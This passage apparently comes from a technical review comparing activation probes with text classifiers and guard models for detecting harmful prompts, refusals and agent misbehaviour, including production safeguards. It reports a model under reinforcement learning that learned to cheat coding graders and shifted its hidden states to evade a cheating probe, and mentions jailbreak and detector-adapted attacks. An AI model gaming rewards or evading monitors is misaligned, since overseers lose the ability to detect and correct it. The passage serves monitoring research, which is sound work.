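where $\pi_{AB}$ is the AUROC with which the probe on A separates the prompts that A refused from those it answered, using only prompts on which A and B disagreed.

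Suppose there are four such prompts. A refuses the first two, B refuses the last two, and the probe on A scores them 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each prompt A refused with each prompt it answered gives four pairs. The refused prompt scores higher in three of them, so $\pi_{AB}$ is 0.75. If the probe on B gives the same four scores, the refused prompt scores higher in only one of B's four pairs, so $\pi_{BA}$ is 0.25 and $\Pi$ is 0. If the probe on B instead scores both of B's refused prompts above the other two, $\pi_{BA}$ is 1 and $\Pi$ is 0.75. $\Pi$ is therefore zero for any score that is the same for every model, and positive when each model's probe follows that model's own refusals.

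On 1,048 prompts, Latent Guard's median $\Pi$ over 78 pairs of models was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. This difference agrees with Zhao and colleagues' report that the two positions carry different signals. The probability that the reply would open with a typical refusal word had a higher $\Pi$, 0.45.

A simpler test would have overstated how well Latent Guard follows the model's plan. Among harmful prompts, its score at the end of the request separated refused from answered ones with an AUROC of 0.71. But a classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model, reached 0.62, because models in general refuse the prompts that look most harmful. When the researchers compared only prompts that equally many other models had refused, Latent Guard's AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.59 at the end of the request and from 0.90 to 0.76 just before the reply.

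The disagreement test is also limited because it cannot detect any part of a plan that all the models share. That part cancels out of $\Pi$, just as a shared judgment does. A value of $\Pi$ near zero therefore rules out a strong link to one model's decision, but it does not prove that a probe reads a judgment.

### Detection at a matched false-alarm rate

Any detector can catch more harmful prompts by flagging more prompts overall. So to compare a probe with a model's refusals, Mishra and colleagues set the probe's threshold to flag the same number of harmless prompts as the model refused. Then they counted the harmful prompts that each caught.

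The test prompts were 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests, reworded to look like the opposite class. Some harmful requests came with a persuasive justification, and others used slang, misspellings or jailbreak tactics. Of the harmless requests, 300 used the same kind of jailbreak tactics, and 236 were ordinary instructions with a word or two changed to sound violent or criminal. The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32.1% of the harmful ones.

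Three of the rival classifiers took only the text as input. One was a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words and word pairs in a prompt and largely ignores their order. The other two used sentence embeddings, where a separate text encoder turns the whole prompt into one vector that reflects its meaning. The researchers trained these classifiers on the same 4,000 examples as the probes. The table gives medians over the 15 models, with all probes applied at the end of the request.

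| Detector | Input | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own refusal | – | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard | Hidden states | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | Hidden state | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Small-network probe | Hidden state | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| Bag-of-words classifier | Text | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Linear classifier on embeddings | Text | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Small network on embeddings | Text | 0.811 | 34.9% |
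| Llama Guard 3, output score | Text | 0.811 | 39.5% |

The linear probe barely beat the matching embedding classifier on AUROC, and it caught slightly fewer harmful prompts. With 1,000 training examples instead of 4,000, the best probe fell behind, 0.77 to 0.80. This suggests that a text encoder with no access to the chat model could detect harmful prompts about as well as the probes at this position. The linear probe also only tied the output score of Llama Guard 3, which the researchers had not trained on any of these examples.

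The text contained far more evidence of harm than these probes extracted. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, reached an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 66.8% of the harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate.

These differences were visible only after rewording. On held-out prompts from the training sources, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998, and even the bag-of-words classifier reached 0.96 to 0.98.

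### The better probe follows the refusal

Latent Guard did better just before the reply, where it caught 43.9% of the harmful prompts, compared with 32.1% for the refusal. Both figures are medians over models. The median gain within a model was smaller, at 7.4 percentage points. The gain was clear in twelve models, and no model showed a clear loss.

Three findings suggest that this probe detects the plan to refuse in finer detail than the refusal itself shows. One is that probes the researchers had built to detect refusal did about as well, catching 40% to 45%.

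The second finding comes from splitting up the gain. If a model refuses a share $r$ of harmful prompts, and the probe flags a share $h_{\text{ref}}$ of those and $h_{\text{ans}}$ of the answered ones, its gain over the refusal is

$$\Delta = -r\,(1 - h_{\text{ref}}) + (1 - r)\,h_{\text{ans}}$$

With the median values of 0.32, 0.94 and 0.18, the probe loses about 2 points by missing refused prompts and gains 12 by flagging answered ones. (The difference of 10 points does not equal the median gain because medians don't combine this way.) All of the gain comes from prompts labeled "answered", and that label is unreliable. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. They had an AI model check 135 harmful prompts' replies that were counted as answers, and it found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial, toned down, or refusals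 that used none of the listed phrases.

That check sampled answers in general, not just those to prompts the probe had flagged. The researchers also read the openings of twelve flagged replies, and three or four complied outright. The probe catches some real failures, but better refusal labels would reduce its advantage.

Third, more training on harm made the probes worse. A linear probe just before the reply scored 8.2 points above the refusal with 200 training examples but 2.5 points below it with 4,000, and its $\Pi$ fell from 0.25 to 0.12. More labels should have helped a probe that read a judgment of harm, but they would make a probe that read refusals rely less on its most useful signal.

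Of the 38 probes, those with a $\Pi$ of 0.18 or less had a median gain of at most 3 points, while those with a $\Pi$ of 0.25 or more gained 4 to 10 points. No probe had a $\Pi$ between 0.18 and 0.25. Latent Guard was not both independent of the decision and better than it at any layer.

### Persuasive and alarming wording

Two results favor the probes. First, when harmful requests included a legitimate-sounding justification, such as preventing fraud, models refused only 4.7% of them, while probes at the end of the request caught up to 26%. On these prompts, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of the linear classifier on embeddings, and the advantage was clear in all 15 models. Both classifiers had the same training examples, so training data cannot explain the difference. This is the study's best evidence that a chat model's hidden states can provide information about harm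 that an ordinary text encoder does not, though the probe needed 2,000 examples of each class to extract it.

The second concerns harmless requests that sound alarming. Qwen3-8B initially declined to "Create a 3-step plan to assassinate procrastination." When the researchers set the false-alarm rate using only prompts like this, the linear probe at the end of the request caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the model's refusals did. The small network on embeddings and Llama Guard 3 each caught only 3 points more than the refusals. The training set included many such harmless requests, which helps explain why the probe did well, but the embedding classifiers were trained on them too and didn't learn to tell them from harmful ones.

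This second advantage comes with more false alarms of another kind. At the threshold that suits alarming prompts, the linear probe flagged 59% of harmless requests with jailbreak wrapping, while models refused 4% of them. An operator could use the probe only where jailbreak-style wrapping is rare in harmless traffic.

### What carries over to guards

The 15 models are chat models, so applying these results to guards is an inference. A guard's upcoming verdict corresponds to a chat model's plan to refuse. A probe near the token where the guard outputs its verdict may just read that verdict and share its errors.

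That cannot be the whole explanation for the probes Sandoval and Topcu used to correct guards' verdicts. Each probe saw only one kind of verdict, so knowing the verdict could not help it, and the output score alone recovered few of the missed items. The probes may still have relied on cues in the text. Sandoval and Topcu's text baseline only counted words and short letter sequences, and in Mishra and colleagues' study a baseline of that type was clearly weaker than sentence embeddings. Training an embedding classifier to predict the same guard errors would be a fairer test.

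Some direct evidence suggests that wording affects guards' hidden states in the same way as their verdicts. Karne found that the internal harm readings of Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 rise when the same request is worded more bluntly. A probe based on such a reading would tend to miss the same indirect requests that the guard misses.

Llama Guard 3's results on the persuasive prompts point to a simpler problem, also seen in the regulatory cases: much of the harm was detectable in the output score, but the threshold was in the wrong place. Rewording lowered the model's AUROC by at most 0.03, yet it flagged only 11% of the persuasive versions of requests it had flagged in plain form.

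The disagreement test would also work on guards, using prompts that two guards classify differently. It would show whether each guard's probe follows that guard's own verdict or an interpretation of the prompt that both guards share.

### How far words alone go

Sadhu and colleagues compared their probe with a bag-of-words classifier. The probe is a single direction, computed from the difference between the average hidden states of compliant and violating texts. The texts came from eleven sources: regulatory cases, three sets of texts on professional conduct, and seven safety benchmarks. They tested each method on every source in turn, after training it on the other ten. Both methods had an average AUROC of 0.728. The probe scored higher on five sources and the bag-of-words classifier on six.

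The probe's largest lead over the bag-of-words classifier was on the regulatory cases, where the probe reached 0.783 and the classifier 0.523. Sadhu and colleagues had deleted the field that states each case's outcome, such as a fine, and they attribute the lead to the removal of such verbal shortcuts. But many shortcuts evidently remained, since the bag-of-words classifier reached 0.896 when trained on other regulatory cases, compared with 0.952 for the probe. The lead therefore shows that the probe's direction transfers to a new subject better than vocabulary does, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the words lack the information.

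Other checks on the regulatory cases gave mixed results. Before the experiments, the researchers set a target that the probe should clearly beat the best simple baseline in at least 12 of 20 regulatory domains. It did so in 11. The strongest baseline was usually a sentiment direction fitted to movie reviews, and it averaged 0.914. But after the researchers subtracted everything that vocabulary, sentiment, length and entropy could predict, the probe's score still had an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.587 for a random direction treated the same way. So the hidden states contained some information beyond these cues.

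The random direction scored above 0.5 because the researchers used its best layer, as they did for the probe. Without subtraction, random directions averaged 0.714. Hidden states that contain a strong signal overlap to some degree with almost any direction, and picking the best of 17 layers favors the largest overlaps. A probe's AUROC of 0.95 is therefore closer to its baseline than a comparison with 0.5 suggests.

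Adding a single compliant-sounding sentence to the end of a text made the probe miss 72.4% of the violations it had caught, while the bag-of-words classifier missed only 3.4% of those it had caught. The probe reads the last token, so wording near the end of the text has a large influence on it.

Tsatsos's results are better for probes. On XSTest, the best text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.73 and prompt length had 0.51, both well below the probes' 0.88 to 0.93. The probes scored higher in every test split for all four models. On OR-Bench, the text classifier fell to 0.64, but the probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.84 and lost much of their lead for three of the four models.

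Matched examples make it harder for a probe to rely on topic. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested five probes on 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same material. A probe could score the harmful request above its partner and still fail as a filter, because harmless requests from some pairs scored above harmful ones from others and no single threshold could separate them. According to Mishra and colleagues, AUROC on these pairs was only 0.59 to 0.69.

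Probes can also rely on cues other than words, such as text length or position in the conversation. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes that detect malicious instructions in the material an AI agent reads. On the standard tests, a classifier given only text lengths and the position in the conversation reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98. Standard probes flagged 41% to 80% of conversations from which the researchers had left out the injection. Adding such conversations and harmless look-alikes to the training data reduced this rate to between 4% and 27% in applications the probes had seen in training. The same data also improved a text-only filter, so the benefit was not limited to classifiers that read hidden states.

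### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorizing its training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to label words with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be a verb and "run" always an adjective. Grammar can't predict these labels, so a probe has to memorize them word by word.

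A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but far better at memorizing random labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because each word's identity is easier to extract from the first layer.

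Safety probes label whole messages, which rarely repeat, so a control has to assign random labels by a feature that many messages share. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this with hidden states, using their position in a chain of reasoning. Its probes predict which states let a model recover the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could predict success partly from position. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. On average, the real probes' AUROC was 0.284 higher than the shuffled control's in a Llama model and 0.263 higher in a Qwen model, so they detected more than position. For a guard, one could assign the random labels by topic or source. Zhang and colleagues applied a related idea to guards with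 their control floor, and also checked for effects of prompt length and memory of individual prompts.

Pimentel and colleagues argue that control tasks reward pure memorization and do not resemble language, in which a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that success on a control task may come partly from the hidden states, which can make each word's identity easy to extract. The paper's own method scored 74% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

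Selectivity also doesn't show whether a probe relies on cues in the text. A probe that predicts the real labels from message length alone would do badly on random labels and so look highly selective.

### Baselines for a claim of hidden knowledge

Recent studies compare probes with several baselines. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about a model's internal information only if it beats both always guessing the most common label and a classifier trained on the prompt's text. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses baselines built from letter sequences, word sequences, 14 surface statistics and the average of the input vectors before the first layer. It also repeats the training with shuffled labels.

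These baselines control for the text but not for the model's output. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe that predicts when irrelevant changes will affect a model's answers to physics questions had an AUROC 0.11 higher than a bag-of-words classifier, but only 0.033 higher than a classifier fitted to the uncertainty of the model's output. The second difference was too small to distinguish from zero with the data available.

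Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, give a clearer example. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the researchers had made the other half invalid with one small change. The model answered "yes" every time. A probe tested on types of argument it had not seen in training reached an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.759 for a measure of word overlap and 0.642 for a separate text encoder. When the invalid conclusions used almost exactly the same words as the valid ones, the probe still reached 0.897.

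Cues in the text can't explain that result, but the output score already contained most of the information. This score, the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits, had an AUROC of 0.887 without any training, and moving its threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the output score had an AUROC of 0.980 and the probe 0.989.

Taken together, a claim that a probe has found knowledge missing from the output has to beat these baselines:

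| Baseline | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Most common label, shuffled labels, or a random direction with the same choice of layers | Luck, including luck in choosing a layer |
| Length, position and punctuation | Surface cues |
| Bag of words or letter sequences | Vocabulary |
| Sentence embeddings, trained on the same examples | Meaning that any text encoder can extract |
| Control task | Memorizing by the probe |
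| Output score, with its threshold and scaling fitted to the same labels | A badly calibrated output |
| The model's own decision, at the same false-alarm rate | A plan or verdict that the probe merely copies |

Researchers can design some tasks to rule out text cues. Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a given position. Every wrong position was the right answer to another question, so a classifier that saw only the position scored 0.500. On long paths, the probe reached 0.58 and the output score 0.54, so there was little hidden knowledge to find. The gap was larger on short paths, where the probe reached 0.70 and the output score 0.59.

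## Do detectors built on probes outperform guard models?

A probe can be a better detector than a guard model without revealing anything missing from the guard's output. An operator choosing between them cares about how much harm each one catches, how many false alarms it raises and how much it costs to run. The most dependable advantage of probes is their lower running cost. Detectors built on probes also beat released guards by wide margins on benchmarks whose labels they were trained on, but the margins shrink or disappear when the benchmark is new or the rival gets the same training data.

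### How SIREN works

SIREN, which Jiao and colleagues introduced in April 2026, combines information from every layer of a general-purpose model. They first average each layer's activations over all the tokens in a text, then train one linear probe per layer to predict whether the text is harmful. The training penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which drives many weights to zero.

They then select neurons, which are single positions in a layer's activations. In each layer, they rank the neurons by the size of their weights and keep the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total. If four neurons have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and the share is 75%, they keep only the first two. In Llama-3.2-1B, a share of 60% keeps 571 of 32,706 neurons.

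Next, each layer gets a weight based on how well its probe did on validation data:

$$\alpha_l = \frac{f_l - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}$$

Here $f_l$ is the F1 score of layer $l$'s probe, and $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores of any layer. If the scores range from 70 to 79, a layer that scores 76 gets a weight of 0.67, and the worst layer gets zero. SIREN multiplies the selected activations by their layer's weight, joins them into one vector and passes it to a small neural network, which outputs the verdict. On Qwen3-4B this adds 14 million trainable parameters.

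Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with guards that other developers had fine-tuned from the same base models. The table gives the average macro-F1 on seven benchmarks. The last column shows the results of training SIREN on a guard's hidden states instead of the base model's.

| Base model | Guard | Guard's verdict | SIREN on base model | SIREN on guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 81.7 | 85.6 | – |
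| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 70.7 | 85.7 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3Guard (4B) | 83.4 | 86.7 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 77.0 | 86.3 | 87.1 |

### What SIREN's lead means

SIREN was trained on the training portions of these seven benchmarks, about 237,000 labeled examples, while the guard models ran as released. It could therefore learn each benchmark's distinction between safe and harmful text. Its largest lead over the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, where it scored 91.2 to Qwen3Guard's 78.3. Without that benchmark, its average lead falls from 3.3 points to 1.7. Qwen3Guard scored higher on ToxicChat and on WildGuard's benchmark.

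On Qwen3-4B, the best single-layer probe scored about 79, below Qwen3Guard's 83.4. Combining the layers added roughly 8 points, enough to pass Qwen3Guard. Little of that gain came from the layer weights, since weighting all layers equally lowered the score by only 1.3 points on the two smallest models.

The main comparison also doesn't test whether guards' hidden states contain information missing from their verdicts, because SIREN reads the hidden states of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, not those of the guards built on them. The last column of the table tests this more directly. There, SIREN on the guards' own hidden states beat their verdicts by 4.2 and 10.1 points. But only SIREN had the benchmarks' labels, and fitting the guards' thresholds to those labels might have closed part of the gap. Replacing the base model with the guard improved SIREN by less than one point, so the guards' safety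 training added little that SIREN could use.

SIREN's results on new data suggest that it learned more than the benchmarks' labeling patterns. On Think, a set of reasoning traces it had not trained on, SIREN beat the larger Llama Guard 3 by an average of 11.2 points. It also caught more unsafe traces than Qwen3Guard's streaming version while the text was still appearing. That test included only unsafe traces, so it did not measure false alarms.

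### TACIT and agent records

Jiao and Anderson's detector, TACIT, applies the same idea as SIREN to full records of an agent's actions. The basic version is one linear probe on a general-purpose model. It takes the last token's hidden state and the average hidden state over all tokens, so on Qwen3-4B it has 5,120 weights and a constant. An ensemble version averages several probes, and a multi-layer version selects neurons across layers, as SIREN does.

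The researchers tested all three on six agent-safety benchmarks with 9,487 records in total. In one test, the training data included part of every benchmark. In the other, they left one benchmark at a time out of training and tested on it. The guards ran as released in both tests, and their scores differ slightly only because the second test used more records. The figures are average macro-F1.

| Detector | Trained on all six | Tested on a new benchmark |
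|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 38.4 | 40.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| AgentDoG (4B) | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Probe on Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Ensemble on Qwen3-4B | 85.4 | 63.3 |
| Multi-layer on Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| Ensemble on Llama-3.1-8B | 85.1 | 62.2 |
| Multi-layer on Llama-3.1-8B | 85.4 | 63.5 |

Poorly chosen guard thresholds do not explain the large lead in the first column. When the researchers fitted a separate threshold for each guard on each benchmark, Qwen3Guard rose to 54.4, Llama Guard 3 to 60.9 and AgentDoG to 65.5. The plain probe on Qwen3-4B, using one threshold for all six benchmarks, still scored 15 points higher than the best guard.

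Most of that lead depended on labels from the same benchmark. On new benchmarks, the probe on Qwen3-4B led AgentDoG by only 1.5 points, and the probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell behind it. On TraceSafe, the Qwen probe dropped from 77.5 to 41.7, which is worse than guessing. Part of the drop may come from keeping the threshold at 0.5, which may not suit new data, as Tsatsos found for prompts.

The multi-layer version's 4.6-point lead is also less useful than it looks. On R-Judge, ATBench and ASSEBench, where both detectors did well, TACIT and AgentDoG tied at an average of 77.5. The whole lead came from TraceSafe, OpenAgentSafety and AgentDojo, where TACIT averaged 54 and AgentDoG 45. Guessing gives about 50, so neither detector would be much use there. The tie is still respectable for TACIT, which was trained on about 7,900 records per test, while AgentDoG was trained on roughly 50,000 records made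 with the same process that produced ATBench.

### Fine-tuning on the same data

Comparisons with released guards reflect differences in both method and training data. To separate the two effects, Jiao and Anderson fine-tuned all the weights of the same two base models on TACIT's training records. They also applied TACIT to the fine-tuned models.

| Detector | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
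| Probe on original model | 80.7 | 81.6 |
| Multi-layer on original model | 86.2 | 85.4 |
| Fine-tuned model's verdict | 84.2 | 85.8 |
| Probe on fine-tuned model | 84.3 | 85.4 |
| Multi-layer on fine-tuned model | 86.5 | 87.0 |

When both methods had the same labels, fine-tuning the model to answer beat the plain probe by about 4 points and roughly matched the multi-layer probe, so reading hidden states had no clear advantage.

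The fine-tuned models also allow a direct test of whether probes can detect what a model's output misses, because the models and the probes were trained on the same records. The plain linear probe gained 0.1 points over the verdict on one model and lost 0.4 on the other, so it found almost nothing that the trained output had missed. The multi-layer version added 2.3 and 1.2 points, and both gains were statistically clear. Some of this may come from averaging, because the multi-layer version combines several classifiers while the fine-tuned model gives a single verdict. An average of several fine-tuned models would be a fairer comparison.

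Training the probe took 0.36 hours, compared with 2.11 hours for fine-tuning. TACIT took 40 milliseconds to assess a record, compared with 53 for AgentDoG, which generates a two-token label, and 215 for Qwen3Guard, which generates about 13 tokens. The probe on Qwen3-4B reads layer 22 of 36, so an operator could also delete the later layers and save about 39% of the computation.

TACIT can score a record at every step while the agent is still working, but a high score may come too early. In one record, a patient asked an agent to adjust the settings of a neural implant, and the agent later changed them without permission. The score was 0.81 after the patient's request, before the agent had done anything. With a fixed threshold, the detector would also stop agents that were about to refuse such a request.

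### Probes against text monitors

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared probes on Qwen2.5-32B's hidden states with two text monitors, using replies that Qwen2.5-32B wrote. One monitor was a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers fine-tuned on data from the same source as the probes' data. The other was the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, without extra training. For complete replies, the researchers set each threshold to give 5% false alarms on separate calibration data.

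| Monitor | AUROC | Harm caught, full reply | False alarms, full reply | Harm caught, streaming | False alarms, streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over tokens | 0.982 | 98.6% | 19.0% | 90.8% | 8.1% |
| Probe, sliding window | 0.971 | 96.2% | 12.2% | 91.3% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 98.3% | 6.2% | 57.5% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (streaming) | 0.996 | 96.8% | 5.6% | 94.8% | 5.8% |

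On complete replies, both text monitors ranked harmful replies above safe ones more reliably than any probe did, although the monitors were much smaller than the model whose hidden states the probes took as input. The monitors' thresholds also carried over better from calibration to test data. The two probes in the table raised two to four times as many false alarms as intended.

The results were closer in streaming, where a monitor checks the reply as the model writes it. The sliding-window probe, which averages its scores over a moving stretch of tokens, caught slightly less harm than Qwen3Guard but raised the fewest false alarms. Qwen3Guard raised its first alarm earlier, at a median of 3% of the way through the reply, compared with 14% for the probe. The fine-tuned text monitor did poorly, so a monitor that works well on complete replies may not work well on partial ones.

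The probes' main advantage was that they needed less computation. The model has to compute its hidden states anyway to write the reply, so a probe adds only a small calculation. Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation as the sliding-window probe. This advantage disappears if the operator has to run a second model just to obtain hidden states, as with SIREN or TACIT when the chatbot's weights are not available.

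Guan and colleagues also used the sliding-window probe to block replies from a 14-billion-parameter model that had lost much of its safety training through fine-tuning on harmless data. This cut the success rate of two standard jailbreaks from 50% to 4%, while needless refusals rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. Text monitors also reduced successful attacks. None of the attacks was designed to get past the monitor.

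### Probes in production safeguards

Even a small guard model is expensive to run on a chatbot with millions of users. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic looked for cheaper ways to detect prompts seeking information about biological weapons. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, they compared probes on the protected model with separate classifiers of several sizes, all trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. They measured detection only at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, because a detector with a higher rate would be unusable.

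A probe on the average hidden state did worse than the smallest classifier, since a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average of a long prompt. A better probe scored every token and kept a running average, in which the newest token counted for half:

$$m_t = 0.5\, s_t + 0.5\, m_{t-1}$$

Here $s_t$ is the score of token $t$ and $m_0$ is zero. The prompt's final score is the highest value of the running average $m_t$. Suppose 100 tokens score 0.1 except for two neighboring ones that score 0.9. The plain average is 0.12, but the running average peaks at about 0.7. This probe's performance fell between that of classifiers using 2% and 9% as much compute as the protected model, and it added almost no compute of its own. Retraining only the model's last layer worked better. It used an estimated 4% as much compute as the protected model and slightly outperformed a classifier that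 used 25%.

The researchers also used the probe as a first stage that decides which prompts a larger classifier should check. If the first stage uses $c_1$ compute per prompt, the second uses $c_2$, and a share $f$ of harmless prompts reaches the second stage, the average compute per harmless prompt is $c_1 + f c_2$. For example, if a probe uses 0.1% of the full model's compute and passes 5% of harmless prompts to a full-size classifier, the average is 5.1% of the full model's compute. Two-stage systems cut compute by more than a factor of ten with little loss in detection. But nobody had attacked these detectors directly, and the researchers warned that probes might do relatively worse under such attacks.

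### Whether combining the two signals helps

Anthropic's next system did face direct attacks. In Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe reads all layers of the protected model while it writes its reply. This creates a training problem: the label describes the whole conversation, but the opening of a harmful conversation is often harmless. The researchers therefore weighted the loss at each token by the probe's own score there:

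$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \ell_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens and $\ell_t$ is the ordinary loss. If a harmful conversation has two positions, with scores of −2 and 2, their weights are 0.02 and 0.98, so the probe can give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty.

To compare detectors fairly, the researchers set each threshold so that the detector refused 0.1% of the real chatbot conversations in WildChat. They measured how many attacks got through using about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to break earlier safeguards. The probe stopped more attacks than a very small separate classifier and almost as many as one based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

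Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped clearly more attacks than either did alone. It also beat combining the two separate classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the other classifier's did, so the probe was more likely than the other classifier to catch attacks that Haiku missed. The researchers chose the mixing weights on the test data, which biases the results in the combination's favor, but equal weights performed close to the best mix.

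This is good evidence for using two different detectors, but it doesn't show that a classifier's hidden states contain judgments missing from its output, because the probe reads the protected model and the output comes from another model. The final system uses the probe to screen all traffic, sends about 5.5% of it to the Haiku classifier, and then combines the two scores. The table compares this system with three earlier designs. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

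| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals of real traffic | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The saving in compute is large, but the gain in robustness is uncertain. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final system. The expected number at the previous system's rate is 1.7, so the difference could easily be luck. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two designs before it.

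Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the added computation at about 1% and compares the probe's signal to the model's gut intuitions. It also describes internal representations as much harder to manipulate than outputs. At Google DeepMind, however, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the detector.

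Their probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the work informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro when instructed to classify the prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Since the probes read Flash itself, the comparison with Flash shows that a probe trained on thousands of labels only matched the answer the same model gave when asked. The benefit was again lower cost, not higher accuracy.

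Combining the two helped here as well. The system used the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sent the 8% of prompts in between to Flash. This gave a lower error rate than either detector alone, though the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so they had the probe use the highest-scoring tokens instead of a weighted average, which reduced the problem.

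### Training a model against a probe

Developers could also use a probe's score to train the model, penalizing hidden states that the probe classifies as harmful. But this training could change the hidden states without changing the model's behavior, which would make the probe useless as a detector.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on two models that readily comply with harmful requests, a Llama model stripped of its refusals and an early Mistral model. For one probe with score $z$, the penalty at each token was

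$$\max(0,\ 1 + z)$$

A token with a score of 0.5 has a penalty of 1.5, and a token with a score of −1 or below has none. A second term kept the model close to its original behavior on harmless requests.

When the probe stayed fixed, the penalty fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful help, and their harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers kept updating the probe to match the changing model, harmful help fell substantially and general ability stayed close to the original. The same method made Qwen3-14B more honest under pressure, raising its score on an honesty benchmark from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several.

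After the training, new linear probes could still detect both harmfulness and dishonesty. AUROC for harmfulness was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models, and for dishonesty it stayed at 0.98 or 0.99. The harmfulness figures come from texts in an existing dataset, so they don't measure how well a new probe would detect harm in replies the trained models write themselves. As a side effect of the training, the models almost never refused openly, and instead reinterpreted harmful requests as harmless or produced broken text.

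A less direct form of training can cause the same problem. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on coding tasks where it could cheat the grading. They lowered the reward whenever a fixed probe detected cheating, but in most runs the model learned to cheat anyway. At first it found forms of cheating that the probe already missed, and later its hidden states shifted so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. Penalties from a judge model that read only the text also failed to prevent cheating in most runs.

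A probe's accuracy before training did not predict how well it kept working once training began. Simulated detectors that made random errors and were right only 70% or 90% of the time did as well as or better than real detectors of equal or higher accuracy. Random errors give the model no pattern to exploit. Wong and colleagues had more success with a probe trained on examples of cheating from the same task. It suppressed cheating even in new runs, but the hidden states in those runs still shifted away from what the probe could detect.

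## How far can stated verdicts, reasons and confidence be trusted for oversight?

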